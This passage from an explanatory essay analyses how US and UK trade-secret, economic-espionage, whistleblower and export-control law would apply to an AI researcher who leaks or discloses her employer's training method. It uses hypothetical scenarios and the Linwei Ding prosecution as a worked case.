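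Economic espionage carries a longer sentence than trade secret theft under section 1832, but it doesn't require an intent to benefit anyone economically. Someone who gives a state a secret only to help its army can commit economic espionage without meeting section 1832's test of economic benefit.

Anna commits neither offence by publishing the approved paper. She is also unlikely to have committed a crime in the conference conversation if she honestly thought she was free to discuss the details, because both sections require her to act knowingly. The Congressional Research Service notes a dispute about how much a defendant has to know. The Justice Department maintains that prosecutors don't have to show that a defendant understood the legal definition of a trade secret. Anna would be in much more trouble if she knew the method was confidential and explained it to impress the stranger, especially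 if the stranger worked for a rival and she wanted to help them.

### Can a leak for nobody's gain be theft?

The anonymous post is the hardest case to prosecute under section 1832. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four* advises prosecutors that they cannot use the section against a person who does not intend anyone to gain economically. The Congressional Research Service reads the text the same way and adds that nobody has to profit, as long as the thief intended someone to. Neither reading binds a court, but the wording of the statute supports both.

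Section 1832 does not cover a leak intended for no one's economic gain, but it is much less clear that Anna's post would be such a leak. The beneficiary can be "anyone", which could include thousands of strangers, and her method is useful mainly because it saves money. If she wrote that small companies deserved a chance to compete, prosecutors could use that as evidence that she intended an economic benefit. She would have a better defence if she wanted other scientists to study the method and did not care who used it commercially. Someone who leaked a chatbot only so that friends could play with it might have a better defence still.

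The statute requires that the accused intend the benefit, but for the injury it is enough to either intend it or know it will happen. Anna surely knows that her employer will lose an advantage. She may know that rivals will save money, but knowing this is not quite the same as intending it. Jurors can infer intent from an obvious result, however, so she would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

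Her post might even raise a question under section 1831. She would almost certainly know that state laboratories abroad read public forums, so a prosecutor could argue that she knew a foreign government would benefit. That reading would turn almost every important leak into espionage, and judges would have good reason to resist it. "Will benefit" is a stronger requirement than "might benefit", and most people who post something publicly don't know which governments will use it.

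Other laws might apply too. The Congressional Research Service lists computer fraud and wire fraud among the charges that prosecutors often bring in trade-secret cases. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed computer fraud, holding that people don't commit it merely by misusing files they were entitled to open. Anna could use that defence because she was entitled to open her files, but someone who broke into a colleague's account to get the method could not.

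### The foundation, with and without Anna's knowledge

If Anna knows that a foreign intelligence service runs the foundation, section 1831 fits well. An organisation doesn't have to look like part of a government to be a foreign instrumentality. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* explains that the term can cover associations and businesses as well as agencies. Anna's sincere belief in open science might explain why she acted, but it would not be a defence, because the offence depends on whether she intended or knew that a state would benefit, and she did.

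If the foundation has deceived Anna, the charge should fail. The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for the western United States, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent would benefit. Anna thought she was helping the public. Doubts about the foundation would not amount to knowledge, though courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. A jury might treat Anna that way if she noticed that nobody could say who funded the foundation and decided not to ask.

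The officers behind the foundation could be guilty even if Anna is not, because section 1831 prohibits getting a trade secret by deception and they know who benefits. Anna has still sent out her employer's secret without permission. Section 1832 might apply to her if she intended the foundation or its users to gain economically, and the company could sue her even without that intent.

British law would be harsher on a researcher who missed the signs. Section 2 of the UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authorisation if the *foreign power condition* is met. It is met, for example, if the person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power and knows this, or "ought reasonably to know" it given what else they know. The connection can be indirect, such as through a company or other front organisation. Anna could therefore be guilty in London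 without realising who was behind the foundation, if the facts she knew should have made it obvious. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

The Act also covers a person who intends to benefit a foreign power, even if nobody from that power has asked for anything. Knowing that a foreign power will benefit is not enough to meet this part of the test. A public leak by someone who wants to help everybody therefore seems to fall outside section 2 more clearly than outside the American espionage offence, unless a foreign power was behind it. The British definition of a trade secret is broader in that it can cover information the owner has not protected, if one could reasonably expect an owner to protect it.

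### Linwei Ding and the missing link to a state

The case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows how much these tests matter. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

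Ding's aims were personal and commercial. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), prosecutors said he started copying Google's files in May 2022. The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. In June, the head of a young Chinese technology company sent him emails indicating that he would become its chief technology officer. Ding owned 20% of the company's stock, helped it look for investors and later founded a company of his own.

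To hide what he was doing, he pasted information from Google's documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. In December 2023 he downloaded them to his own computer.

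His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported. Even if that is true, it does not defeat a charge under section 1832, because copying a secret with the necessary intent is enough. Judge Chhabria refused Ding a new trial on the theft counts, citing "overwhelming evidence" that he had meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

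The state connection was much weaker. Before the trial, Chhabria had read section 1831 broadly, ruling that a foreign government does not have to sponsor a theft or receive the secrets, and that a benefit could be strategic or reputational. But he warned prosecutors that they would have to show a benefit to the Chinese government, not just to "China as a country."

They tried to do so with evidence that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies. Most of it came from late 2023, months after he had finished uploading the files behind the theft charges. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria found it very hard to infer from this what Ding had intended in April 2023. In the August ruling, Chhabria went further and found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that he meant to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage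 by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as writing that, at most, Ding had later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026). By October, Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

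No report of the case suggests that Ding thought Google's methods should be public. He wanted exclusive use of them. Section 1832 fits him much better than it fits Anna, because his conviction rested on a hope of profit that she may not have when she posts her method. His acquittal would also help her if the foundation had deceived her, because prosecutors would have to show that she knew the truth when she sent the method, not just that she learned it later and kept quiet.

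### Civil claims and whistleblowers

A leaker who escapes prosecution can still lose in court to an employer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue over misappropriation, which includes disclosing a secret one had a duty to keep. The owner does not have to show that the leaker wanted anyone to profit or that a foreign state was involved. Remedies can include double damages, lawyers' fees and orders to stop using or spreading the secret. Anna has probably also broken her employment contract.

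Anna's company could sue over the anonymous post and over both versions of the foundation. It might also have a claim over the conference conversation, though it would have to show that she had a duty to keep those details secret. Money would rarely repair the damage. A court can order her to take down the post, but once enough competitors have read the method, it is no longer a secret.

American law gives whistleblowers narrow immunity. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833, people are not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. This could protect Anna if she reported that the method involved illegally copied data, for example. It would not protect her if she posted the method publicly, or if she disclosed it only because she believed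 the company should share its methods.

Private auditors such as METR are not government officials, so employees normally need their employer's permission to talk to them. It is therefore important for a company to write down in advance what its staff may tell an auditor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids employers to retaliate against some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. It covers dangers that may not break any existing law, but it protects employees only when they report to particular people and gives them no right to publish.

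### Published technology and controls on weights

Export rules add another test, which can favour openness. The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to *published* technology, meaning technology made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. A paper, a freely accessible web page and a talk at an open conference can all qualify, as can a manuscript that an author sends to foreign reviewers and intends to make public. The rules also exempt fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily share, but not work whose results they have agreed to keep secret for commercial reasons.

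Anna's approved paper is therefore free of these controls, whoever reads it. Her conversation with the stranger does not count as publication, even at an open conference, because only one person hears it. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in Chicago. Sending that technology privately to the foundation is also an export if the foundation is abroad. Whether she would need a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. General methods for training AI models have usually not needed a licence for most destinations, but special restrictions cover military uses and blacklisted organisations.

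The export-control definition of "published" depends on whether the public can get the material, and does not expressly require the owner's consent. Once someone has posted a leaked method anonymously, people who later send it to each other may therefore be free of export controls, even though the leaker broke the law or a contract. The leak can still harm the method's owner, since export rules protect national security and foreign policy rather than a company's property.

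The United States first tried to control model weights directly in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, with a rule covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The United States then had no enforced control aimed specifically at weights, though the restrictions on military uses and blacklisted recipients remained. The rule lasted only four months, so anyone sending weights abroad would need to check the current regulations.

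Open weights are exempt because a government can't usefully license the export of a file that anybody can download. Under this exemption, the law can treat publication and secret transfer in opposite ways even when the same foreign laboratory ends up with the same weights.

### Would a believer in openness agree to a secret transfer?

The law distinguishes between public and secret disclosure, which roughly matches a conflict within the appeal to openness. The reason someone who believes in open science would post Anna's method publicly is not a reason to give it secretly to one state.

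One reply is that a state that is behind also gains from a public leak. Suppose Anna's company is 12 months ahead of two foreign states, and her method accounts for half of that lead. If she posts it and both states can use it, both end up six months behind. If she secretly gives it to one of them, that state ends up six months behind and the other stays 12 months behind. Either way, the state she would have chosen gains six months on the company. An intelligence service that only wanted to catch up could therefore be content with a leak, and Anna could help it without acting against her beliefs.

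This is a good objection, but the state would usually have reasons to prefer secrecy. A public leak warns the company, which can investigate and change its plans. It also gives the method to the state's other rivals. If American competitors have more chips, they might use the method better than the state could and pull further ahead. The example assumes that everyone can use the method equally well, which is rarely true.

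Overlapping interests make it harder to tell what a leak means, because a foreign intelligence service might encourage a leak that the leaker sincerely believes is in the public interest. In Britain, such a leak could be an offence if the leaker knew, or should have known, that a foreign power had instigated it. A rival state's gain alone is poor evidence that the state was involved, because a public leak helps nearly everyone who is behind in AI.

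Another reply is that a believer may consider it fair to arm the weaker side, as Theodore Hall did. An AI researcher today might likewise think that one company or country with far better AI than everyone else would be more dangerous than two that could restrain each other.

As in Hall's case, that is an argument about the balance of power, not open science. But people often hold both beliefs and may not notice when they move from one to the other. An appeal makes this shift when it begins with the right of all scientists to knowledge and ends with the needs of one country's scientists.

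A believer could make a better case if the recipient were a laboratory that releases its models. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a secret gift from Anna to one of them might eventually reach the public, but only as a better model. The weights would not necessarily reveal how the developer had selected its data, and it could keep the method to itself. If Anna wanted the public to have the method, posting it would be more direct. A public post would probably start an investigation at once, so her remaining reason for secrecy would be fear of getting caught, which is understandable but unrelated to openness.

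The conflict therefore gives a sincere believer a reason to refuse a state that identifies itself. It offers almost no protection against the disguised foundation, because Anna thinks she is giving the method to the public. Some organisations receive secret documents and then publish them, so a request for a private handover doesn't prove that the foundation is lying. She could ask who funds it and what it has published before, but a front can also publish real work, as the North Korean hackers' research blog did with articles by real guests. If the foundation failed to publish her method, that would be much better evidence, but the state would already have the method by then.
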